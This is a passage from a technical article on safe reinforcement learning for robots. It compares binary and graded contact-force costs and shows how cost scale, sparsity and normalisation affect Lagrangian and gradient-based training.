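| Symmetry | Average | Difference between an action and its mirror image | 0.1 | 0.07 |

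On slippery ground a robot's foot may always slide a little, so a binary cost for any sliding would penalize movement that the robot cannot avoid. A limit on the mean slip speed allows some sliding but discourages a lot of it. Joint torque has a binary cost because motors have rated limits.

All seven robots met every limit in simulation. Kim and colleagues also recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with the real Raibo, and its costs for joint position, velocity and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002. Their algorithm uses a penalty that rises steeply as a cost approaches its limit, instead of a Lagrange multiplier. When they changed the two settings tenfold in either direction, two of the four variants exceeded the 0.35 limit on unwanted body motion, with values of 0.44 and 0.45.

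The probabilities here are per step, so the limits are less strict than they may sound. The policy runs at 100 steps per second, so a limit of 0.025 on body contact allows an average of 2.5 contact steps every second. The joint costs measure the fraction of a robot's 12 controlled joints that are outside their range, so they are not quite probabilities. The same limit would let one joint stay out of range 30% of the time if the others never left theirs.

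### Are physical units enough?

Kim and colleagues argue that average constraints are easy to set because their limits, unlike reward weights, have familiar units. An engineer who wants the feet to rise at least 10 cm enters a limit of −0.1 m, which is negative because the method only handles upper limits.

They illustrate the difference by training a robot to trot without knocking its body or sliding its feet. With rewards alone, this took nine rounds of adjustment. The weight on body contact went from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the contacts nearly disappeared, and the penalty for sliding then took four more rounds. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each requirement. A slip limit of 0.1 m/s produced a mean slip of 0.05 m/s on the first attempt.

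This is good evidence for constraints over hand-tuned penalties, but not for graded costs over binary ones. The other two constraints in the trial, on body contact and gait, were binary and also worked at the first attempt. Binary constraints can also use physical units to define a violation. Kim and colleagues could read the permitted joint ranges from a robot's description file. But they set their limits on foot slip and unwanted body motion from training logs, and the body-motion cost averages a speed in metres per second with turning rates in radians per second.

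A safety budget is harder to interpret for contact force, which none of the eleven constraints limits. Suppose each of the three earlier examples occurs in a 500-step episode with no other contact. The mean force is then 2.4 N for the press (A), 0.5 N for the 250 N blow (B) and 9 N for the light lean (C). A limit of 1 N on the mean would reject the press and the lean but accept the blow. A mean of 1 N indicates very little about the hardest contact in the episode, even though 1 N itself is easy to picture as roughly the weight of a small apple.

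For a walking robot, the mean can be uninformative. Over many strides on level ground, the average upward force on the feet must equal the robot's weight, about 294 N for a 30 kg machine on Earth, whether it steps softly or stamps. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon, therefore limits the peak impact force of the feet.

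A total or a mean is the right quantity when the harm adds up. *ECO* (2026), which presents a method for humanoid walking, recommends cumulative constraints for long-term requirements such as energy consumption. A battery loses the same charge from one large drain as from many small ones of the same total. Foot slip is perhaps similar, if the concern is gradual loss of ground. The harm in a cracked cup or an injured hand does not add up this way, so being able to state a mean force in physical units does not make it a good limit.

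### Frequency and severity in one number

A binary cost with a force threshold lets the designer set the force limit separately from how often the robot may exceed it. For example, the designer might allow forces above 50 N on no more than one step in 1,000. To make the robot gentler, the designer can lower the force limit, which some policies take as an input, without changing the permitted frequency. Similarly, Kim and colleagues made a robot crawl under an obstacle by changing the permitted body height and hip angles while keeping the other parameters from ordinary walking.

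A budget on raw force has neither setting, only a total. The excess-force cost keeps the force limit, but its budget combines frequency with severity:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\mathbb{E}[N]\times(\text{average excess per violating step})$$

With a budget of 10 N, all of these policies are equally acceptable:

| Violating steps in 100 episodes | Average excess on those steps | Expected excess per episode |
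|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 N | 10 N |
| 100 | 10 N | 10 N |
| 5 | 200 N | 10 N |
| 1 | 1,000 N | 10 N |

A budget on graded costs treats a thousand barely noticeable violations as equivalent to one violent impact. That may be right for slow wear on a gripper, but few people would accept it for contact with a person.

Combining the two also makes the force limit harder to adjust. If the designer raises it from 50 N to 55 N, the binary costs of the press and the blow stay at 20 and 1. The press's excess-force cost falls from 200 N to 100 N, while the blow's falls only from 200 N to 195 N. The same budget of 10 N then permits twice as many presses but almost no more blows. To keep the old frequency of presses, the designer would have to halve the budget, which would also halve the permitted frequency of blows.

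### When software reads newtons as violations

What a cost means can depend on the safety software. MASA-Safe-RL, the library that logs a violation whenever a step's cost is 0.5 or more, can also use that cut-off to determine whether an episode passes. Its *Step-wise Probabilistic Constraint* accepts an episode if the fraction of steps at or above the cut-off is within a limit, which is 1% by default.

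With raw force in newtons, the 45 N lean would make 20% of the steps in a 500-step episode count as unsafe and fail the test. If the forces were in kilonewtons, the 250 N blow would have a cost of 0.25 and would not count as a violation. Excess force in newtons works better because the cut-off only raises the threshold from 50 N to 50.5 N, but the test still does not account for the size of the excess.

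MASA-Safe-RL's *Cost Function* guide allows graded costs. Its example assigns 10 to a collision and 0.1 to being near an obstacle, so the two fall on the correct sides of the cut-off. The cost function receives only labels such as "collision", so grading by force would require labels that encode it, for example one for each range of newtons.

MASA-Safe-RL's *Core Concepts* defines the budget as a limit on the expected total cost, but the monitor in *Source code for masa.common.constraints.cmdp* checks each episode's total against a budget that defaults to 20. If half of a policy's episodes total 30 and the rest total 0, the average of 15 is within budget, yet the monitor marks half of the episodes as failures. For raw force with a 50 N limit, dividing every reading by 100 would align the limit with the 0.5 cut-off, but the user would also have to divide the budget by 100.

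## How often does each kind of cost give the learner a signal?

A budget can change a policy only through costs the robot has recorded. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, the chance that a batch of 100 episodes contains none is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots. At 1,000 steps per episode, a batch of that size holds 30 episodes and would contain no violation 74% of the time. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

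When a batch contains no violation, its average cost is 0 and the multiplier falls, whatever the policy's true cost. Suppose each violation lasts one step and the budget is 0.005 per episode. The policy's true cost of 0.01 is then twice the budget, yet 37% of batches lower the multiplier. The average over many batches is still correct, so the multiplier eventually rises. A batch without violations also trains the cost critic on zeros, which lowers its forecasts. The policy update can use what the critic learned from earlier batches, but nothing in the new batch shows which actions came close to a violation.

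*SB-TRPO* (2025) presents a training method with a theoretical guarantee that small updates improve both reward and cost. Its training curves depart from the guarantee, and the paper gives sparse costs as one reason. In its navigation tasks, a cost of 1 occurs only when the robot touches a hazard. The method in *COP-Q* (2026) compares the estimates of several critics, but these barely differed when a binary signal recorded whether a walking robot was still upright. The method lost its advantage over a standard pair of critics, and training became unstable for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

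### Grading by force leaves the same gaps

An excess-force cost with the same threshold is as sparse as the binary cost, because $\max(0,F-F_0)$ is above zero exactly when $F>F_0$, which is also when the binary cost is 1. Both costs are therefore zero throughout 37% of batches. Grading adds information only in the other 63%, where it shows how far the force exceeded the threshold in each violation.

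*FORGE* (2024), a method for training robots to assemble parts, subtracts a penalty of this kind from the reward: $\beta\max(0,\lVert F\rVert-F_{th})$, where $\beta$ is a fixed weight and $F_{th}$ is the force threshold. With a threshold of 50 N, contacts at 5 N and 49 N both receive no penalty.

Empty batches are especially wasteful for algorithms that learn only by comparing episodes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs a group of $G$ episodes from the same starting scene and scores each one against the others. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, apply it to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all the episodes in a group succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from and the algorithm discards the group. With a success rate of $p$,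 the average number of episodes needed for one usable group is

$$\frac{G}{1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}}$$

With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, this comes to 14 episodes. The formula also applies to a binary violation. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, a usable group takes about 104 episodes. The number is the same if 99% do, because a group is uninformative whether all of its episodes contain a violation or none do.

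Deng and colleagues break these ties with a graded score based on the largest force on any object the robot was not supposed to touch. They give it a weight of 0.2, so that every success still outranks every failure. Two failed episodes get different rewards if one involved a harder collision. An excess-force score would separate them only if at least one collision exceeded the threshold. Their score is part of the reward and has no budget, but a graded cost would break ties in the same way.

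### Signals before the violation

Lowering the threshold makes nonzero costs more frequent. The 45 N lean in episode C has zero cost at a threshold of 50 N. At 40 N, its binary cost would be 100 and its excess-force cost 500 N. But the budget then restricts contacts that the designer considered acceptable. The designer can choose a larger budget to compensate, or keep the constraint at 50 N and add a separate cost at 40 N with a looser budget of its own.

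*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* combines an excess-force penalty with a term that applies below the threshold. This term penalizes the difference between the actual force and a target at least 1 N below the threshold. For lifting a box with a threshold of 2 N, the target is 1 N when the commanded hand position is well inside the box. Each newton above the target adds 0.02 to the penalty up to the threshold and 0.04 beyond it, so easing off at 1.5 N already reduces the penalty. The term also penalizes forces below the target, which suits a task that requires a grip but would make little sense for training a robot to avoid collisions.

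For collisions, the designer can attach a cost to proximity. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, train a drone to fly between pillars. Their cost depends on the clearance $s$, the distance from the drone's centre to the nearest pillar's surface, which is negative inside the pillar. Apart from some smoothing at the surface, and with the settings they used, it is

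$$c(s)\approx\begin{cases}e^{-4s} & s\ge 0\\[2pt] 1+\tanh(-s) & s<0\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is in metres. The exact formula gives these values:

| Position of the drone | Clearance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Well clear | 1 m | 0.02 |
| Approaching | 0.5 m | 0.14 |
| Close | 0.25 m | 0.37 |
| At the surface | 0 m | 0.97 |
| Inside | −0.25 m | 1.24 |
| At the centre of a pillar | −0.7 m | 1.60 |

A binary collision cost would be 0 in the first three rows. This cost rises throughout the approach, so the learner can distinguish a near miss from a distant pass without hitting anything. It never exceeds 2, which stops the deepest penetrations from dominating training. As with a lower threshold, safe behaviour has a nonzero cost. If the algorithm simply summed the costs, 100 steps at a safe 50 cm would count the same as 14 steps at the surface, which is one reason to avoid a plain sum.

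A cost on every step is useful only if it changes as danger approaches. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, a pretrained model that rates how well an image matches a text, to compare views of a simulated racing car with descriptions of an imminent crash. The scores did not rise in the 40 steps before each collision, so this dense signal gave no warning.

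Another approach keeps the binary violation but moves its cost to earlier steps. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded episodes in which only the first unsafe step, if any, has a cost of 1. A cost critic trained on these labels for highway driving made predictions near zero even when the car was already dangerously close to others.

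1. Train a network to predict an episode's total cost from the part of the episode seen so far.
2. Set the cost of each step to the change in that prediction.
3. Correct the last step so that the costs add up to the original total.

If the predictions in a four-step episode were 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the episode ended in a violation, the new costs would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which still total 1. Because no episode's total changes, every policy has the same expected cost as before, and the best policy within the budget is also the same. This holds only for undiscounted totals, since discounting would give the earlier costs more weight.

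The method spreads the information from rare violations over more steps, but it still needs some violations in the data, because without them the network has nothing to predict.

### When every contact is a violation

Binary and graded costs differ sharply when the problem is no longer too few violations, but a policy that violates the limit every time and so records plenty of cost.

Suppose an arm makes one contact per episode, lasting one step, with a force of 100 N for each m/s of approach speed. (The earlier spring model gives this peak force for a mass of 1 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m.) The 50 N threshold then corresponds to 0.5 m/s. The policy draws the speed $v$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.05$ m/s, and training adjusts $m$. The learner needs the gradient, the rate at which the expected cost changes with $m$.

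The expected binary cost is the probability of a violation, $P(v>0.5)$. Raising $m$ slightly shifts the whole bell curve to the right. The probability that moves across the threshold is the height of the curve at 0.5 m/s times the size of the shift, so the gradient is that height:

$$\frac{d}{dm}P(v>0.5)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(0.5-m)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

For the excess-force cost, write the speed as $v=m+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. When the speed is above 0.5 m/s, the excess is $100(m+\sigma z)-50$, which grows by 100 N for each m/s added to $m$. When the speed is below 0.5 m/s, the excess is 0 and a tiny change in $m$ leaves it there. Averaging the two cases gives

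$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,100v-50)\big]=100\,P(v>0.5)$$

| Mean speed $m$ | Chance of a violation | Gradient of the binary cost | Expected excess force | Gradient of the excess-force cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.003% | 0.003 | 0.00004 N | 0.003 |
| 0.5 m/s | 50% | 8 | 2 N | 50 |
| 0.7 m/s | 99.997% | 0.003 | 20 N | 100 |

The two gradients have different units, so each is best compared with other values in its own column. At 0.7 m/s, the binary gradient is about 1/3000 of its value at the threshold, while the excess-force gradient is twice its value there. Slowing the arm by 0.01 m/s would reduce the expected excess by 1 N but would hardly change the chance of a violation. In a batch of 100 episodes at this speed, every episode is a violation 99.7% of the time. The binary cost is then 1 throughout the batch, and the learner has no lower-cost episode to compare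 with.

Raising the multiplier compensates poorly for such a small gradient. Suppose the reward increases by 1 for each extra m/s. At 0.7 m/s, the multiplier on the binary cost would have to exceed about 370 before slowing down became worthwhile. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, that would take about 3,900 updates. The arm would then slow to about 0.3 m/s, where reward and penalty balance again, although 0.42 m/s would meet the budget. Holding it at 0.42 m/s takes a multiplier of only about 0.5. Under the excess-force cost, a multiplier of 0.01 is enough to start slowing the arm at 0.7 m/s.

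At a mean speed of 0.3 m/s, both costs give the learner almost no signal. This is mostly harmless, since there is little to correct and the gradients grow if the policy speeds up, reaching 1.1 for the binary cost and 2.3 for the excess-force cost at 0.4 m/s. It is more worrying on a real robot whose rare violations have a cause other than speed, such as a person stepping into its path, because those violations may be severe. A threshold of 35 N would restore the signal at 0.3 m/s, raising the gradients to 4.8 and 16 respectively.

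How weak the binary signal becomes also depends on how much the policy explores. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.1 m/s would make the binary gradient at 0.7 m/s about 200 times larger, but it would also make a policy with a mean of 0.3 m/s exceed the threshold in 2.3% of episodes. If contacts last many steps, the binary cost still falls when the robot shortens them, so a policy that always exceeds the threshold can learn to press for less time. However, it doesn't learn to press more gently until some of its forces fall below the threshold.

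### Estimating the gradient without differentiating the cost

The formulas above give the exact gradient, but a learning algorithm has to estimate it from episodes. Policy-gradient methods, which include the usual versions of the Lagrangian loop described earlier, need only the value of the cost. In the approach-speed example, each episode contributes

$$c\,\frac{v-m}{\sigma^2}$$

where $c$ is its recorded cost. With $m$ at 0.5 m/s, an episode at 0.54 m/s has a binary cost of 1 and contributes $0.04/0.0025=16$. An episode at 0.46 m/s has a cost of 0 and contributes nothing. The average over many episodes is 8, the correct gradient. The cost enters only as a multiplying number, so it doesn't matter that it jumps from 0 to 1.

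*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of estimate is correct on average even if the cost or the physics is discontinuous, provided that the policy is smooth and explores with normally distributed noise. The paper's upper bound on the estimate's variance does not depend on how steep the cost is, but it grows with the square of the largest possible total cost, so very large forces can make the estimate noisier.

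Chen and colleagues' gradient for the probability of a fully safe episode also needs only zeros and ones. In the simplest version, an episode contributes to the gradient only if every step was safe, so a policy that fails in 99% of its episodes learns from one in 100. The improved version weights each action before the first violation by a critic's estimate of the chance of staying safe from then on, so an episode that goes wrong near the end can still contribute.

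### Differentiating through a simulator or a learned model

A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the motion, the force and finally the cost. When these derivatives are accurate, a learner that uses them usually needs far fewer episodes than a policy-gradient method. With a binary cost and a threshold of 50 N, the derivative of the cost with respect to force is zero everywhere except at exactly 50 N, where it does not exist. For example, forces of 60 N and 60.001 N both have a cost of 1, so the derivative gives the learner no signal to reduce the force.

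Suh and colleagues use the same 0-to-1 step to show how this estimate goes wrong. In the approach-speed example with $m$ at 0.5 m/s, every sampled episode would give a derivative of 0, although the true gradient is 8, so sampling more episodes would not correct the estimate. For the excess-force cost, the same method gives a derivative of 100 for each episode with a violation and 0 for every other episode, which averages to the correct gradient of 50.

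The wrong answer also looks reliable, because identical zeros have no variance. This matters for algorithms that combine both kinds of estimate. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, study mixtures in which the differentiated estimate gets the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{V_0}{V_0+V_1}$$

where $V_0$ is the variance of the policy-gradient estimate and $V_1$ that of the differentiated one. With a binary cost, $V_1$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, so the mixture relies entirely on the estimate that is always zero. Both Suh and colleagues and Onoda and colleagues propose tests that detect such cases and switch back towards the policy gradient.

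A designer could replace the jump with a steep ramp, much as *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) replaces the indicator with a smooth curve. As the curve gets closer to a step, its gradient approaches the true gradient of the safety probability but becomes harder to estimate from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the cost rises from 0 to 1 over 0.1 N, which is 0.001 m/s of approach speed. With $m$ at 0.5 m/s, only about 0.8% of episodes land on the ramp, and each of those has a derivative of 1,000. The average over all episodes is still 8, but 45% of batches of 100 episodes contain no episode on the ramp and give a gradient of zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. A ramp 10 N wide would mostly avoid it, but the cost would no longer closely match the violation count.

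A graded cost can still jump where the physics does. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. A tiny change in the throw decides whether the ball clears the wall, and in some regions small changes don't affect the distance at all. The differentiated estimate got stuck there, while the policy gradient found the best throw. A robot arm swinging past a person has the same problem. Shifting its path by two centimetres may reduce the force from 250 N to zero, where the derivative is also zero.

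Onoda and colleagues confirmed these failures but found them less important on standard simulated robots. On a four-legged robot and a one-legged hopper, with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than the usual settings, weighting the two estimates by variance separately at each time step worked best, without any test for jumps. This result is encouraging for differentiating through contact, but it doesn't help with a binary cost, whose derivative is zero however well the algorithm controls variance.

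*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing gradient before contact. In its example, a billiard shot misses and the target ball does not move, so the derivative does not show how to aim better. The paper's method calculates derivatives as if nearby bodies pushed on each other slightly before touching. It keeps the ordinary contact forces in the simulated motion, because the artificial ones would make a four-legged robot hover above the floor. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) instead softens the simulated contact, allowing small forces just before touch, and notes that averaging derivatives cannot generally recover the effect of a true jump. Either technique could provide a slope before the collision for a graded cost on raw force. For an excess-force cost, the softened force would also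 have to exceed the threshold, and a binary cost would still have a derivative of zero.

A learned model can fail even when no derivatives are used. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The training data contain no example of the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy trains on these predictions and chooses the unsafe action for its reward. Real episodes then show the violation, and the multiplier rises after every update. But the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of 0, so raising it doesn't change the policy until the model learns to predict the event.

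An excess-force cost would fail in the same way, because it too would be 0 throughout the training data. A model that predicts the force itself can learn from every contact, including a harmless one at 45 N. It might extrapolate from those to a harder blow, but the extrapolation could be wrong.

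## How does the size of a graded cost affect Lagrangian training?

The designer chooses the unit of a graded cost. The unit does not affect which policy is best, but it changes how quickly a Lagrangian method finds that policy. The spread of severities also matters, because it makes the average cost harder to measure.

### The same constraint in newtons and kilonewtons

Suppose the designer multiplies every cost, and the budget, by a constant $a$. The constraint $aJ_c\le ad$ allows exactly the same policies as $J_c\le d$, so the best policy stays the same. With a new multiplier $\lambda'$, the training objective is

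$$J_r-\lambda'(aJ_c-ad)=J_r-(a\lambda')(J_c-d)$$

This matches the old objective when $\lambda'=\lambda/a$, so the ideal multiplier is the old one divided by $a$.

A fixed step size $\eta$ breaks the equivalence. Each update now adds $a\eta(J_c-d)$ to the multiplier. The penalty on a contact is the multiplier times the contact's cost, and that cost is also $a$ times its old value. For a contact with old cost $c$, one update therefore raises the penalty by

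$$a^2\,\eta\,(J_c-d)\,c$$

Going from newtons to kilonewtons makes $a$ equal to 1/1000, so the penalty builds up a million times more slowly.

In the earlier approach-speed example, the arm had an expected excess force of 20 N at an average of 0.7 m/s, and a multiplier of 0.01 per newton was enough to start slowing it down. The table assumes a budget of 10 N, a step size of 0.1, and an arm that stays at 0.7 m/s until the multiplier is high enough to slow it.

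| Unit of force | Amount over budget | Multiplier needed | Rise per update | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 N (the threshold) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 1 kN | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

When the cost is measured in newtons, the first update raises the multiplier to a hundred times the necessary value. If the arm then slows so much that the next batch has no excess force, the second update returns the multiplier to zero. When the cost is measured in kilonewtons, the arm keeps hitting things for 10,000 updates.

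Default settings are therefore risky for a force cost. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe-learning library SafePO, starts the multiplier at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, the limit Ray and colleagues used for binary costs. Even for ordinary benchmarks, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. High values can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to violations.

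SafePO's code also divides the combined reward and cost signal by $1+\lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. This divisor depends on the unit used for the cost. With the multipliers in the table, it is 1.01 for newtons and 11 for kilonewtons, so the reward signal is about a tenth as strong with kilonewtons.

### What normalising repairs

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied the matching problem for rewards. If all rewards grow by a factor $\rho$, the ideal multiplier grows by $\rho$, and so must the step size. (A change in the cost is harsher, since the step size must then shrink by $a^2$.) Their remedy rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient:

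$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r-u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c,\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}$$

With this scaling, a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. In one experiment, the rewards of a simple navigation task were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training differed greatly between the three versions without the scaling, but the learning curves were nearly identical with it.

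The remedy only half corrects for a change in the scale of the cost. It removes the unit from the policy update, but the multiplier still rises by $\eta$ times the overrun, which is measured in that unit, so one factor of $a$ remains. The arm in the table would need a multiplier of 1 whether force is measured in newtons or kilonewtons, but would reach it after 1, 50 or 1,000 updates, depending on the unit.

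Rescaling also causes problems when violations are rare. In a batch without any, the cost gradient consists mostly of critic errors, and dividing by its small length enlarges those errors to the size of the reward gradient. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used the same rescaling with a running average of $\beta$, which should reduce this effect. Even with the rescaling, the best fixed multiplier depended strongly on the task and the cost limit.

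Another option is to normalise the cost advantage, which measures how much more cost followed an action than the critic predicted. The algorithm subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. This also removes the cost's unit from the policy update but leaves it in the multiplier update. Applying Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, to the multiplier has roughly the opposite effect. The multiplier then moves at the same pace in any unit, but the penalty still scales with the cost.

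Normalising also discards the overall scale of the costs. If the robot halves the force of every contact, the normalised advantages stay the same, and only the multiplier update reflects the improvement. As violations become rare or uniform, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages can become very large. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) prevents this by setting a lower limit on the divisor that scales with the average return.

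The effect of a cost's size also depends on whether the algorithm normalises reward and cost separately or after adding them together. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for GRPO, which scores each episode against others from the same starting scene. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the force cost has one of 200 N, the two are uncorrelated, and the multiplier is 0.01. Normalising the sum gives the reward a weight of 0.45 and the cost a weight of 0.89. Doubling the multiplier raises the cost's weight only to 0.97 but cuts the reward's to 0.24. Raising the multiplier therefore mainly weakens the reward signal, and a single 1,000 N impact in a group would weaken it further.

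With separate normalisation, the multiplier sets the cost's weight directly. On a driving benchmark with indicator costs, separate normalisation raised the share of ordinary scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, against a target of 99%. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. They still update the multiplier from the raw violation rate. This suits an indicator cost, but if the cost were a force, the update would again depend on the unit of measurement.

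A severe impact can also obscure milder differences within the cost itself. In a group of eight episodes, four with no excess force and four with 20 N, the two kinds differ by 2 standard deviations. If one of the 20 N episodes had been a 1,000 N impact instead, the remaining 20 N episodes would differ from those with no excess force by only 0.06 standard deviations.

### Severity makes the average harder to measure

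Choosing a good unit does nothing about noise. Suppose an episode contains a violation with probability $p$, and that the cost of a violation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\mathrm{CV}=\sigma/\mu$ for the relative spread. The episode's cost $X$ is zero without a violation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=p\mu,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X^2]=p(\mu^2+\sigma^2)=p\mu^2(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$$

The variance is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2$. Averaging over $N$ independent episodes divides it by $N$. Taking the square root and dividing by the mean gives the relative error of the measured average cost:

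$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}{p}-1\right)}$$

A binary cost has a CV of 0 if each violation lasts one step. With $p=0.01$ and 100 episodes, its relative error is 1.0, compared with 2.2 for a graded cost with a CV of 2. The graded cost would need about five times as many episodes to match the binary cost's accuracy. For example, reducing the error to 10% would take 49,900 episodes instead of 9,900. The binary cost loses some of this advantage if violations vary in length, because its CV is then above 0.

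A CV of 2 is not extreme. It arises if 90% of violations exceed the threshold by 15 N and the other 10% by 300 N. The true average cost is 0.435 N per episode, but only about 10% of 100-episode batches contain a 300 N violation. Roughly 85% of batches underestimate the average, and the rest may overestimate it many times over. With a budget of 0.4 N, the multiplier would fall slightly after most batches and rise sharply after a few.

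This noise averages out slowly. Suppose the true cost is twice the budget, the policy stays the same, and the multiplier stays above zero. The multiplier's expected rise then exceeds twice its random variation after about 16 updates with the binary cost and about 80 with the graded one. Near zero, the noise also biases the multiplier upward because the algorithm doesn't let it fall below zero, so an unlucky batch can penalise a policy that is within budget.

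The cost critic has to learn from the same rare impacts. Critics usually train on squared error, so a forecast that is 300 N too low adds 400 times as much to the loss as one that is 15 N too low, and changes the network's weights 20 times as strongly. The critic may then forecast too high a cost for similar but harmless states until later batches correct it. Meanwhile, the policy update discourages whatever the robot happened to do before the impact.

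### A thousandfold change in the penalty

Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, changed the size of a cost and its limit together. A simulated robot hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, starting from a policy that imitated 25 demonstrations. On its way to the ball, the hand had to stay inside a cylinder, and each violation had a fixed cost. They tried three pairs of settings:

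| Cost of a violation | Cost limit | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 250 | 25 |

The constraint is the same in every row, yet the hand took longer to learn the task with a larger cost. The number of violations fell at much the same pace in all three. (Lowering the limit alone also slowed learning, but that makes the constraint stricter.)

The $a^2$ argument cannot explain this result because Jain and colleagues used Constrained Policy Optimization, which has no multiplier that builds up over time. In exact arithmetic, its updates would not depend on the unit of cost. The cost critic is a plausible cause, since its targets were up to a thousand times larger, but the experiment did not isolate it. The experiment covers only one task with a fixed cost for leaving a region, so it shows that scale can matter outside Lagrangian methods but provides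 no evidence about varying forces.

### Why the exact multiplier jumps

Calculating the best multiplier for the current policy, instead of adjusting it in steps, works badly, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and budget $d$, the only part of the objective that depends on the multiplier $\lambda$ is $\lambda(d-c)$. This is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range. With a budget of 25 and a maximum multiplier of 10, a cost of 24.9 gives a multiplier of 0 and a cost of 25.1 gives 10, and this jump would occur even if the cost were measured perfectly.

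Adding a quadratic term, $\lambda^2/2\beta$, turns the line into a curve with its minimum at $\lambda=\beta(c-d)$, within the permitted range. (This $\beta$ is a setting, unrelated to the gradient ratio above.) The multiplier now changes smoothly, but it is positive only while the policy is over budget, so if the task needs a multiplier $\lambda^*$, the policy settles $\lambda^*/\beta$ over budget. With $\beta=0.1$, the arm in the first table would settle about 0.1 N over budget if its costs were in newtons. If they were in kilonewtons, the formula gives 100 kN, which is effectively no constraint.

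Structural Dual Adaptation adds a second measure of cost so that the penalty can begin earlier. When the multiplier is between its limits, it satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=c+m(\lambda)-d$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is another average of the episodes' costs, with more weight on episodes that have a high reward after the penalty. An episode with discounted reward $R$ and discounted cost $C$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best episodes. A short numerical search finds the multiplier. If every episode costs the same, $m$ equals $c$ and the penalty starts at half the budget. With a budget of 25 and $\beta=0.1$, a cost of 20 gives a multiplier of 1.5.

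Yu and colleagues compared this with the Lagrangian version of PPO on simulated running robots with a budget of 25. They counted how often the logged cost exceeded the budget during training:

| Robot | Lagrangian PPO | Structural Dual Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 38.7% | 6.7% |
| Walker2d | 41.7% | 13.0% |

The average overshoot fell by 94% and 71%. Costs were steadier because the multiplier responded faster, even though it moved about ten times as much per update as in the ordinary method. On HASARD, a benchmark with first-person camera images, the faster-responding method was the only one tested that kept its average cost within budget in all 18 settings.

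Starting the penalty early explains only some of the improvement. A version with a fixed early start exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant, compared with 6.7% for the full method. The quadratic term seems less important to the final result. Without it, the multiplier's average change was nine times larger, but the final cost on Ant stayed under budget and the reward fell by less than 4%.

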